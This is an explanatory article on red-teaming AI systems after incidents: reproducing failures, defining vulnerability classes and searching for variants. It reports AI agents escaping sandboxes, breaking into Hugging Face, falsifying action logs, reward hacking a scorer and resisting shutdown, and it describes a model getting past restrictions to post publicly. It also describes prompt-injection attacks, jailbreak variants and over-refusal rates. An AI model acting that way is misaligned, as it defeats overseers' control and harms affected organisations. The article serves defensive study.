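# Red-teaming after an AI incident: testing the fix and finding related weaknesses

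## What testing after an incident is for, and where the practice came from

Incident-driven red-teaming means attacking an AI system again after it has failed, starting from the known failure and its repair. Red-teaming in general means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find out how it fails. An incident is an event, in everyday use or during a test, in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit that its developer or user had set. A repair is any change the developer makes to stop the failure, whether to the model itself, the filters around it, its instructions, its permissions or its surroundings.

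For example, a shopping assistant might read product pages on the web and recommend a product. It is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as opening pages or sending messages as well as answering questions. A seller hides an instruction in one page for any AI reader to rank that product first, and the assistant does so. This is a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in content that an agent reads and meant to redirect the agent. The developer adds a filter that removes the hidden sentence, and the recommendations on that page return to normal.

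The developer still does not know whether the repair will hold once the seller rewords the sentence, or what else fails for the same reason. The same instruction might also work if it appeared in a customer review or an image caption. Someone also has to decide which of the tests used to answer these questions are worth keeping for later models.

The root cause of an incident is the condition whose removal would have prevented it and others like it. Here, the root cause is plausibly that the assistant does not separate the text it reads from its user's instructions. A vulnerability class is the set of all failures that share one root cause, and a variant is a different input or situation that triggers a failure of the same class. The filter dealt with one failure in the class and left the root cause in place.

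Red-teaming after an incident overlaps with several other kinds of work. Red-teaming before release begins without a known failure, so testers spread their effort over many categories of harm, whereas after an incident they can examine a single class in depth. A forensic investigation reconstructs one event (what the system received, what it did, and whom it affected), which an investigator can do without trying any new attacks. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report flaws, and each report can prompt the same kind of testing as an incident. Routine regression testing reruns a stored set of tests after every change to check that old failures have not returned. Red-teaming after an incident adds new tests to that set.

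Writers define "red-teaming" differently. Spring and Bawa reserve the word for third-party evaluation in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) use a looser working definition in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, where it means structured testing for flaws that typically involves the developer. They complain that the field has no agreed scope or criteria. They also want red-teaming to include verifying that a fix does not introduce new problems, which is essential when testing after an incident.

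### Origins in software security

The "red" in red-teaming comes from the Prussian army's war game of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams for computer systems in the 1980s. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, did much to establish the routine of returning to a flaw after an attack. Since 2019 its members have studied zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has released a fix, or patch.

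Maddie Stone, a researcher on the team, regarded the discovery of such an attack as a gift to defenders, because attackers would rather keep both the flaw and their way of using it secret. The aim should be to make them start from scratch each time. To that end Stone (2022) set out four tasks for the period after an attack:

- Root cause analysis establishes what the underlying flaw is and how it may have got into the code. The next two tasks generally depend on it.
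- Variant analysis is the search for similar flaws. Researchers look for the same pattern elsewhere, audit the affected component more thoroughly, and work out why their automated tests missed the flaw.
- Patch analysis compares the proposed or released patch with the root cause, to see whether it removes the flaw or merely breaks the one demonstration that came with the report.
- Exploit technique analysis examines what the flaw gave the attackers and how they used it, so that defenders can block the method as well as the flaw. Stone observed that vendors do this much less often than they patch.

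A series of attacks on Microsoft's Internet Explorer shows what happens when this work falls short. The part of the browser's script engine that reclaimed unused memory failed to track certain variables, so a script could keep using memory that the engine had already freed. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) recounts that researchers caught attackers exploiting one such variable in December 2018 and another in September 2019. The original demonstration of the September flaw still worked after users installed Microsoft's patch. Another patch in November fixed that flaw and one variant. In January 2020 attackers were exploiting a further variant, which differed from the September flaw only in how the script referred to the variable. Google attributed all four exploits to the same group, which had used the same exploitation method each time.

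Stone used such cases to draw a distinction that also applies to AI. A correct patch stops all exploitation of the flaw it addresses, and a comprehensive patch applies the fix everywhere it is needed, including to variants. A patch is complete only if it is both. Microsoft's September patch was not even correct in this sense. Apple's iOS provides a clearer example. Its developers tried to stop an overflow by checking that a size stayed below a maximum, but they did not check for a minimum.

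Of the 24 exploited zero-days that researchers detected in 2020, Stone found that six were closely related to flaws that were already public. In the first half of 2022, she counted at least nine variants of previously patched flaws among 18 exploited zero-days, including four variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2021. She judged that more comprehensive patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reported 17 variants among 41 zero-days for the full year.

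These are small numbers, and they cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Stone doubted that anyone had exploited one of the six flaws from 2020, a Firefox bug, but kept it on the list because the vendor's advisory said it had been exploited. The rise from 25% to just over 40% is even harder to interpret. Google offered four possible reasons and thought a mixture likely, and two of the four amount to defenders getting better at spotting variants. The counts therefore show that a good part of the known attacks needed no new kind of flaw, but not that patches got worse. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, against 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, but did not give the share that were variants, so these later totals do not settle the trend.

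The reasons for narrow repairs are mostly organisational. In MIT Technology Review's *Google says it's too easy for hackers to find new security flaws*, Stone blamed limited time and poor incentives, which lead security teams to check only the immediate flaw and move on. In the same article, John Simpson, a researcher at the security firm Trend Micro, described a vendor that had fixed one line of code and left the same type of flaw on the next. People who report flaws also contribute, because they often do not examine the patch. An AI developer with a failure in the news and a product offline is under the same pressures, and can quickly write a filter that blocks a single sentence.

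### The flaw that returned

Even a complete fix can later be undone. In a second post, Stone (2022) traced a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, that developers had fixed in 2013 and that attackers were exploiting by January 2022. The flaw was in the code for the browser's history, where one part of the program could release a stored page state while another part was still using it. The 2013 developers did nearly everything right. They closed every route to the flaw, including routes that the original report had not mentioned, added further safeguards, explained their reasoning in the code's records and submitted a test with the fix.

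Then, in late 2016, other developers tidied up the surrounding code. In December one of them removed the protection on one of the routes, apparently because an earlier clean-up had made it look unnecessary, and the flaw stayed open for five years. The December change touched 95 files, adding 1,336 lines and deleting 1,325, and Stone thought it unreasonable to expect any reviewer to understand the security implications of every line.

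This is the classic argument for regression tests, although in this case a test already existed. When Stone ran the 2013 test against the vulnerable version of WebKit, it didn't cause a crash. The test reached the fault by a different route from the one that had reopened, and the extra safeguards added in 2013 had blocked the mechanism it relied on. A test for each route that the developers had closed would have had a better chance of catching the change in 2016. For AI systems, the same reasoning favours incident-derived evaluations, which are sets of tests built from an incident and its variants, over a single stored copy of the input that caused the incident.

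### What changes when the system is a model

Opinions differ on how far these habits transfer to AI. Spring and Bawa hold that AI systems are software and differ from other software only in degree. Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations run in the wrong order. Such errors are hard to reproduce and to trace to a line of code. Spring and Bawa add that no general method can prove in advance how an arbitrary program will behave. Majumdar and colleagues also want AI testers to learn from security practice, but concede that it may not transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically.

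Language models routinely present difficulties that ordinary software presents only occasionally, and this affects each of Project Zero's tasks. Spring and Bawa are right that none of these difficulties is wholly new.

A model may refuse a request on one run and comply with the same request on the next, because it typically composes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a range of likely continuations. Rerunning an exploit against a patched browser usually gives a definite result in one attempt, but one clean run of a repaired model is little evidence that the fix works. Testers therefore have to measure how often the model fails over many runs.

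A fault in a model also can't be traced to a line of code. Stone found the origin of the WebKit flaw by reading the history of a single function until she reached the change that had reopened it. A model's behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training, 3.8 billion of them even in a model small enough for a smartphone, and a developer can't identify a faulty one by reading the file. The root cause of a model's failure is therefore usually a hypothesis, which testers support or undermine by seeing which variants fail. The ordinary software around the model is an exception. If the shopping assistant could also place orders without the customer's approval, an engineer could find that permission and remove it.

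Another problem is that nobody can list every possible input. This is also true of ordinary programs, but their code shows which routes lead to a fault. To find those routes in WebKit, Stone altered the program so that any test reaching the suspect function would fail, ran the 80 existing tests for that area, and found five that reached it. Natural-language requests can't be traced this way. This makes it hard to prevent jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Suppose, for example, that a quiz company trains its model never to give away an answer, and a player gets one by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads it aloud. The company can train the model to refuse that request, but the player can then ask for a song, switch to Dutch, or work toward the answer over ten innocent-looking messages.

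Finally, retraining a model to stop one failure can change unrelated behaviour, because all of the model's behaviour depends on the same weights. A quiz model trained to withhold answers may start to withhold hints as well. A browser patch can also have side effects, as the 2016 clean-up did, but in that case the engineers could look up what had changed.

### An early AI version: the Phi-3 "break-fix" cycle

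*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker, Portet and colleagues, 2024) describes the five-stage cycle that Microsoft used in 2024 to prepare its small Phi-3 language models for release. The developers assembled safety training data, trained the model on it, and ran benchmarks to choose promising versions. A separate red team then attacked those versions, and the developers used the weaknesses it found to decide on the data for the next round. They repeated the cycle several times and reported that it dealt with many more risks than a single round of training typically could.

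The cycle is a forerunner of incident-driven red-teaming. It ran before release and was not prompted by an incident, but in both practices the attackers try again after each fix.

Harmful responses to the red team's prompts were 75% less common, on average, in models that had been through several rounds of this training than in models without it. The red team's findings had also guided the training, so the figure mostly describes attacks of a kind the developers already knew about. The red team's later test of Phi-3.5-MoE, a successor model, in four languages hints at attacks the figure leaves out. The model typically refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but a role-playing strategy spread over several messages worked in all four languages.

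Haider and colleagues also measured unnecessary refusals, using a public set of 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the first group and 26.4% of the second, while Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% and 12.4%. Across the models they tested, those that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. The comparison is between finished models, so it does not isolate the effect of safety training on any one of them. A model can also refuse most harmful prompts without refusing many harmless ones, as a Llama 3 model from Meta did, with rates of 81.5% and 2.4%. A developer who tested Phi-3-small only on the harmful prompts would have thought the repair almost perfect and missed that the model refused more than a quarter of the harmless ones.

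## Reproducing the failure and naming its class

Before testers attack the fix for an incident, they need to reproduce the failure, find out which conditions it depends on, and decide which other failures belong to the same class. They start from an event that nobody planned, often with an incomplete record of it, whereas the Phi-3 red team could repeat any attack it had devised.

The following example, with invented events and figures, shows the steps and continues in later sections. An office worker uses an AI mail assistant that can read her mail and calendar, open her files and send messages. She asks it to summarise her week. The description of one calendar invitation, sent by someone outside the company, contains a hidden instruction for any AI reader to forward a private salary file to an outside address. The assistant forwards the file and then produces an ordinary summary.

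### Preserving and replaying the situation

The developer first saves everything that may have influenced the assistant: the exact model version, the instructions from developer and user, the invitation, the assistant's permissions and a log of its actions. The developer also saves the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and limits. Some of this disappears quickly. The developer may replace the model within weeks, and some harnesses condense a long session into a summary, so the model acts on text the user has never seen.

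METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, wants outside investigators to have much more than this after a serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that its requests include the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar episodes. METR would also like ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. It concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

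Testers then rebuild the situation in an isolated copy, with a dummy salary file and an address they control, and run the assistant again. They need more than one such replay because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single sample of a model's reasoning is also not enough to understand what caused its output.

Suppose the assistant forwards the dummy file in 13 of 20 replays, which gives the testers a baseline. If it had never forwarded the file, they still could not have dismissed the incident as a fluke, since the failure might be rare or the reconstruction might lack something that mattered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) likewise cautions that, in the company's own replays, a misbehaving model may not take the same unwanted action each time.

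### Changing one factor at a time

Once testers have measured a baseline failure rate, they change one thing, replay the situation many times and compare the rates. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short program containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". The model claimed that the function would return values from 2 to 9, but the true range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b", with no other change, reduced this to 1 in 30. Other neutral names also suppressed the error, while "upper" and "lower" brought it back. The model had apparently relied on the names without working through the arithmetic.

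The testers of the mail assistant do the same. The assistant forwards the file in none of 20 replays when they remove the hidden instruction, in 12 when they reword it, in 12 when they change the sender to a colleague's address, and in 14 when they put the instruction in an ordinary email. The wording, the sender and the calendar don't seem to matter much. Deleting the whole invitation would have taught the testers less, because it would have removed the instruction, the sender and an appointment together. Karvonen and colleagues excluded edits that change several things at once when they assembled their test set. They also excluded behaviour that shifts after almost any rewording, such as the name a model gives to a character in a story.

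Testing factors singly in one reconstruction has a weakness, because the results may hold only in that reconstruction. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), varied 12 factors independently and at random. They collected over 600,000 runs from 23 models in 11 test situations, each of which gave the model an opportunity to do something its users would disapprove of. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, in which the odds of the unwanted action are

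exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)).

Here b sets the baseline for a given model and situation, and each c is the contribution of one factor F. Odds are useful because they put rare and common failures on the same scale. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 33% to 50%, although the second is far larger in percentage points. But the formula adds separate contributions, so it would not reveal two factors that matter only in combination.

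Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a trap they call circular analysis, which is especially relevant after an incident. Suppose researchers keep adjusting a scenario in which someone threatens to shut a model down, until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. Many other changes would probably have had the same effect, because the researchers had picked a setup that happened to produce an unusually high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. Testers replaying an incident can also rerun the unedited situation alongside each edit, and include a few edits that should make no difference. If those edits also stop the failure, the reconstruction is fragile and the testers can't yet name a cause.

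Investigators often get ideas about which factor to change from the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. *Model Incrimination* recommends reading this text for hypotheses and then checking them by altering the environment. The check matters because the same act can have different causes. UK AISI gives the example of a model that deletes important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding, rather than to pursue a goal of its own. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that puts a bug into the software that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or confused, and the two cases need very different repairs.

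A model's own explanation of its behaviour is a poor substitute for testing what caused it. In one case study in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Kimi K2.5 quite often reported wrongdoing on its own initiative during a simulated email task, and it cited many motives at once. Removing the ethical content from the scenario had the largest effect on its behaviour, although ethics was not the motive it cited most often.

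UK AISI met a similar difficulty when it investigated a July 2026 security incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) compared eleven models and varied how many clarifications each received in the condensed summary of its earlier work. Most of the models consistently stated that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. Mythos 5 continued attacking most consistently, and it and Opus 4.6 most often gave incorrect answers about the situation. The investigators sorted the models' faulty reasons into 15 types. Such answers are worth collecting, but they are themselves a behaviour that needs explaining.

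Investigators also cannot yet skip the replays by looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system three tools that read a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. The system did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.

### How widely to draw the class

The testers can now say that the mail assistant failed because it treats text written by outsiders as if its user had written it, which is much the same root cause as the shopping assistant's. This explanation only summarises replays they have already run, so to test it they need to predict a failure that nobody has seen. If it is right, an instruction inside an attached document should also work. They try this, and the assistant forwards the file in 11 of 20 runs. They should also predict where the assistant will not fail. If it receives only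 the times and titles of appointments, an instruction hidden in an appointment's description should have no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues give a real example of predicting both where a failure should recur and where it shouldn't. A model converting a user's code to MATLAB, a programming language for numerical work, replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The proposed explanation was that the model had a strong tendency to plot sine waves in MATLAB. The model did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. Even so, the researchers warn that many of their most compelling explanations are probably partly wrong or incomplete.

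The predictions depend on how widely the testers draw the vulnerability class. The mail assistant's failure fits at least four definitions:

| Definition of the class | What testers would try | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| This text | The same sentence again | A reworded sentence falls outside the class |
| Any invitation | New wordings, senders and positions within an invitation | Ordinary emails and attachments fall outside |
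| Any untrusted content | Invitations, emails, attachments, shared documents, web pages | Testers can only sample the class |
| Any agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out | Every product with these three features | The class mixes different models and causes |

A narrow definition of the class makes a repair look better than it is. If the class is "this text", a filter that blocks the sentence passes every test, and the developer is in the same position as Microsoft with the Internet Explorer patches that Stone described. Defining the class as "any invitation" is better, but it still leaves out failures with the same cause, as the replays with an ordinary email showed.

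The widest definition has the opposite problem, because it lists the conditions for a leak without explaining why this assistant obeyed the instruction. Some agents with all three features will resist hidden instructions and others won't, and neither result would be evidence against the definition. No manageable set of tests could represent every such agent. The definition is still useful to product designers, because removing any one of the three features prevents this kind of leak. For example, an assistant that can't send anything outside the company can't forward the salary file to a stranger. But it might still obey a hidden instruction to delete the week's appointments, because the root cause would remain.

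"Any untrusted content" is therefore the most useful class for testing this assistant. It covers more than the original incident, and testers could disprove predictions based on it with a few dozen replays.

### A long-running model that posted in public

Real incidents are rarely this easy to diagnose. In July 2026 OpenAI described how an internal model, designed to work alone for long periods, had misbehaved. One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions, got past the restrictions meant to keep it offline, and posted on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had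 already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

OpenAI did not give a separate root cause for this episode. When describing its repairs, it said that its models had become worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer. By that account, the class of failure is roughly "instructions forgotten late in a long run".

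A verification engineer who had spent decades checking chips and self-driving vehicles saw a conflict between instructions of different authority. The contest's instructions were not a prompt injection, because OpenAI had in effect asked the model to follow the contest's rules by giving it the contest as a task. But OpenAI had also made an explicit exception, which should have taken priority. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already covers such conflicts and tells models to check with the user before costly or irreversible actions. In OpenAI's public tests for the Model Spec, the engineer found 47 prompts for the general rule on whose instructions come first, but none for the clause about authority that a user delegates implicitly. OpenAI says it tests agents' behaviour internally, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

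If forgetting is the cause, the model should obey early in a run and fail late, and a reminder shortly before it posts should help. If the conflict is the cause, the model should sometimes fail in short runs too, and should stop failing once the contest's posting instruction is removed. Replaying short and long runs, each with and without the conflicting instruction, could distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI's account doesn't include this comparison. The success of the memory training is some evidence for forgetting, but the training could also have taught the model to give more weight to what its user says.

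One detail supports the engineer. According to OpenAI, earlier models gave up on the public submission because they were less persistent and could not get past the restrictions. They had apparently also set out to follow the contest's instructions. If so, the confusion over instructions existed before the incident, and the change was that a model could now act on it.

Experiments on shutdown show how much such a conflict can matter. The research group Palisade found that some models resist being shut down in the middle of a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traces this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to finish the task. When the researchers stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. That study tested one model in one environment, while *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some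 Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, whose behaviour differed substantially. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Since the system prompt normally has the higher authority, "the model follows the wrong authority" is too simple a description, and testers need to vary where an instruction appears as well as who gave it.

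The engineer proposed a map for organising such tests, borrowed from the methods of chip verification. It has four dimensions that testers can set:

- The source of the instruction, which may be the user, material that belongs to the task, or untrusted content that the model comes across.
- The type of conflict between instructions.
- Whether the resulting action is reversible.
- The point in the run at which the conflict arises: early, in the middle or late.

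Testers then record what they can only observe, such as how the model got round a limit, whether it said what it was doing, and whether it followed the higher authority, raised the conflict with the user, or did neither. The public posting covers one small part of the map, where the instruction came from task material and OpenAI could not fully undo the action. The mail assistant's leak is a related case in which the source was untrusted content. Another would be an agent told to prepare a software release without publishing it, working from a checklist whose last step is to publish.

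### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The more serious case began with too narrow a diagnosis. In spring 2026 OpenAI was training and testing agents in environments meant to cut them off from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. During May some agents began leaving messages for others in an internal service that supplied software packages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They advised that the test could continue.

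The service broke down on 4 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, responders found that agents had taken control of it. On 5 and 6 July they revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the requests agents could make to it. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had regained internet access and a shared message board. Over the following days they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect its agents with that attack until 20 July.

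The first repair treated the problem as a compromised service. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen it weeks earlier. Some of the agents had been trained while the board and the internet access existed, so rebuilding the service could not remove whatever they had learned from using them. If the responders had named a wider class, such as "agents stuck on a task use any shared service to get help or get out", they could have predicted that the agents would look for another way.

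In its later analysis, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of behaviour:

- Reward hacking, in which agents seek a good score by means the task's designers did not intend.
- Persistence on tasks that seem impossible.
- Unauthorised communication between agents.
- Adoption of goals from other agents.

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. These impossible tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An impossible task was roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

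This is strong evidence that unsolved tasks were involved, but it doesn't isolate them as the cause. Agents were also more likely to join the board the more reasoning they did, and an agent with an unsolvable task has reason to keep going. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of time spent, testers would have to give agents solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same limits on how long they could work. In one relevant OpenAI experiment, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more under ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. Because both changed together, the result shows that the agents' surroundings matter a great deal, but not how much each change contributed.

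Investigators also emphasize different motives for the agents' behavior. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the roughly 700 agents who took part were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the expected answers but believed the scorer would reject answers they had not reached in the intended way. OpenAI's account also mentions this belief, which was mistaken because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The difference affects the repair, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents who already have them, whereas giving credit for reporting that a task is impossible might remove their reason to cheat.

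Replays could help settle the matter, but Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Cutting off access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it left the investigators dependent on records. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part of the agent's activity. In around 7%, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, apparently as small trials. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and it made errors that they did not catch for some time. Sol was also the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents, and it remained in public use, so testers could still replay the situation with it. Its behaviour would be only indirect evidence of why the research model acted as it did.

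## Searching for related weaknesses

Once testers have chosen a class, they must search it for unreported failures. They can vary the incident systematically, have a program or human specialists attack the system, or review records of past runs and of other systems. Each method starts from different material and misses different failures, so testers usually have reason to use more than one after a serious incident.

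### Varying the incident systematically

Systematic variation starts from the dimensions of the class, such as those in the verification engineer's map. Testers list a few values for each dimension, combine them, and run the system on the combinations. For the mail assistant, with "any untrusted content" as the class, the list might look like this:

| Dimension | In the incident | Other values to try |
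|---|---|---|
| Content type | Calendar invitation | Email, attachment, shared document, web page |
| Sender | Stranger outside the company | Known supplier, colleague |
| Requested action | Forward a file | Delete an appointment, reply with private details, add a guest to a meeting |
| Language | English | German, Hindi, a mixture of two |
| Timing | At once | At the user's next request, the next day |

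These values give 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 720 combinations. Testing each one 20 times would take 14,400 runs, and a sixth dimension with five values would raise that to 72,000.

Testers can reduce the number of runs by sampling most heavily around the incident. Fourteen of the combinations differ from it in one dimension and 77 differ in two. The testers might run the 14 twenty times each, the 77 five times each, and a random 100 of the remaining 628 three times each, for a total of 965 runs. The near neighbours get more runs because they probably share the incident's cause, and because an attacker whose method stops working tends to try a small change first, as the group attacking Internet Explorer did. The random sample is there in case the testers have misjudged what counts as near.

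Software testers also reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. For the table above, 20 well-chosen combinations are enough to pair each value with every value of the other dimensions. Given enough runs, this exposes any failure that depends on two values together, but it can miss one that depends on three.

Testing changes in pairs matters because one change can alter the effect of another. In the earlier replays, making the sender a colleague had little effect. Suppose that telling the assistant to wait for the user's next request cuts the leaks to 6 in 20 runs, but that the assistant forwards the file in 18 of 20 when both changes are made. Testers who varied one thing at a time would have dismissed the delay as a weaker attack.

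The results show where the system fails and where it doesn't, and they further test the suspected root cause. They don't measure how often the assistant fails in general, because the testers deliberately spent most of their runs close to a known failure.

The method misses anything that nobody wrote down. For example, the table has no row for an instruction split between two messages or passed on by another AI assistant. Its rows also reflect what the testers already believe about the cause, so a wrong belief can affect the search as well as the explanation.

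### Automated attackers

An automated attacker can work without a list of values if it has a goal, such as getting an agent to send an email that its user never asked for, and a way to test attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the attacker the company uses against the agent in Atlas, its web browser. The agent views pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, so it constantly reads text written by strangers.

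The attacker is itself a language model. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. It searches in a loop:

1. The attacker proposes an injection.
2. A simulator works out how the browser agent would respond, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker studies the record, revises the injection and tries again.
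4. After several rounds it commits to a final attack.

The record is much more useful to the attacker than a pass or fail result, because it shows where the agent's reasoning identified something as suspicious. OpenAI hides this reasoning from outside users, which gives its own attacker an advantage over outside attackers. Reinforcement learning also suits attacks whose success becomes clear only after many steps. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red-teaming provoked simple failures, such as producing a particular phrase or taking a single unwanted action. The Atlas attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps.

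In OpenAI's example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email, treated its contents as an instruction, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. The attack combined two of the dimensions in the table, a delay and a damaging action, though no one had listed them beforehand.

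OpenAI uses the attacks it finds in two ways. It trains new versions of the agent against them, giving priority to those that currently succeed, and it had already released one such version to all Atlas users when it described the system. Staff also examine records of the attacks for weaknesses outside the model, such as in the monitoring or the safety instructions the model receives. The work responds to an incident when staff see outsiders using a new technique, which they can feed into the same loop to look for more attacks like it.

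OpenAI didn't publish how often the attacks worked before or after the retraining. The company considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved. It did report that the attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This is good evidence that the program added something, but it doesn't show how much.

Such an attacker learns whatever its scoring rewards. If the score counts only emails sent, the attacker is not rewarded for finding that the agent will also delete files. It may return a hundred versions of one successful trick, all of which may exploit the same weakness. Its results also depend on how closely the simulator matches the real browser, since an attack that works in one may fail in the other.

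#### Generating scenarios from a description

Other programs search for a type of behaviour instead of a method of attack. One is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A tester writes a short instruction describing a situation, and an auditor model then simulates the user and the tools in a conversation with the target model. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript. The current version comes with more than 170 ready-made instructions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

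A model may behave differently if it notices it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added countermeasures to this, along with 70 new scenarios. The third version followed in May 2026, when Anthropic passed development to an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). An add-on called Dish can now run the target model with the system prompt and harness it has in real use, which Anthropic says makes the set-up far more realistic.

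Petri 3.0 also incorporates Bloom, a tool that measures one chosen behaviour in depth. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) suggests using Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to find out how widespread it is. After an incident, testers already know which behaviour to measure, so they can often start with Bloom.

Bloom works in four stages. A model first reads a description of the behaviour, with example transcripts if the tester has any, and works out what to look for. It then writes scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out. In the third stage, a model acts these out with the target, playing the user and any tools, and in the fourth, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. For the mail assistant, testers could enter "acts on instructions written by outsiders" and supply the transcript of the leak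 as an example. They can also set how much the scenarios differ. At a diversity of 0.2, a set of 50 consists of ten distinct situations and four altered versions of each.

To check that Bloom measures something real, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to adopt ten odd habits and compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two for every habit except self-promotion. When the researchers read those transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked 40 transcripts much as human readers did, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order.

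Bloom's results depend heavily on which model does the searching. One of the odd habits was becoming peppier over the conversation. The instructed and ordinary models differed on this habit by about one point when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, and by about six points when other models did. Testers who had used only GPT-5 could easily have missed the habit. The scenarios also vary with the model that writes them. For a set of political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while xAI's Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model did.

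When one model generates all the scenarios, they reflect how that model represents the behaviour. Testers can reduce this dependence by repeating the search with a different model, and by specifying the details of the environment known from the incident so that the auditor doesn't invent them each time.

The scenarios may still not resemble real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard it was to distinguish Petri's transcripts from real ones. In tests for reward hacking, the average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when they gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, but testers can't count on that for every behaviour.

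### Human specialists

A specialist starts from the incident record and the suspected cause, and adds knowledge of the people, products or technology around the system. At the mail assistant's company, a payroll manager might know that an outside provider sends a monthly spreadsheet with a comments column that anyone at the provider can edit. She puts an instruction in that column, and the assistant follows it. The testers' table included attachments, but none of the testers knew about this spreadsheet or that the assistant routinely opened it.

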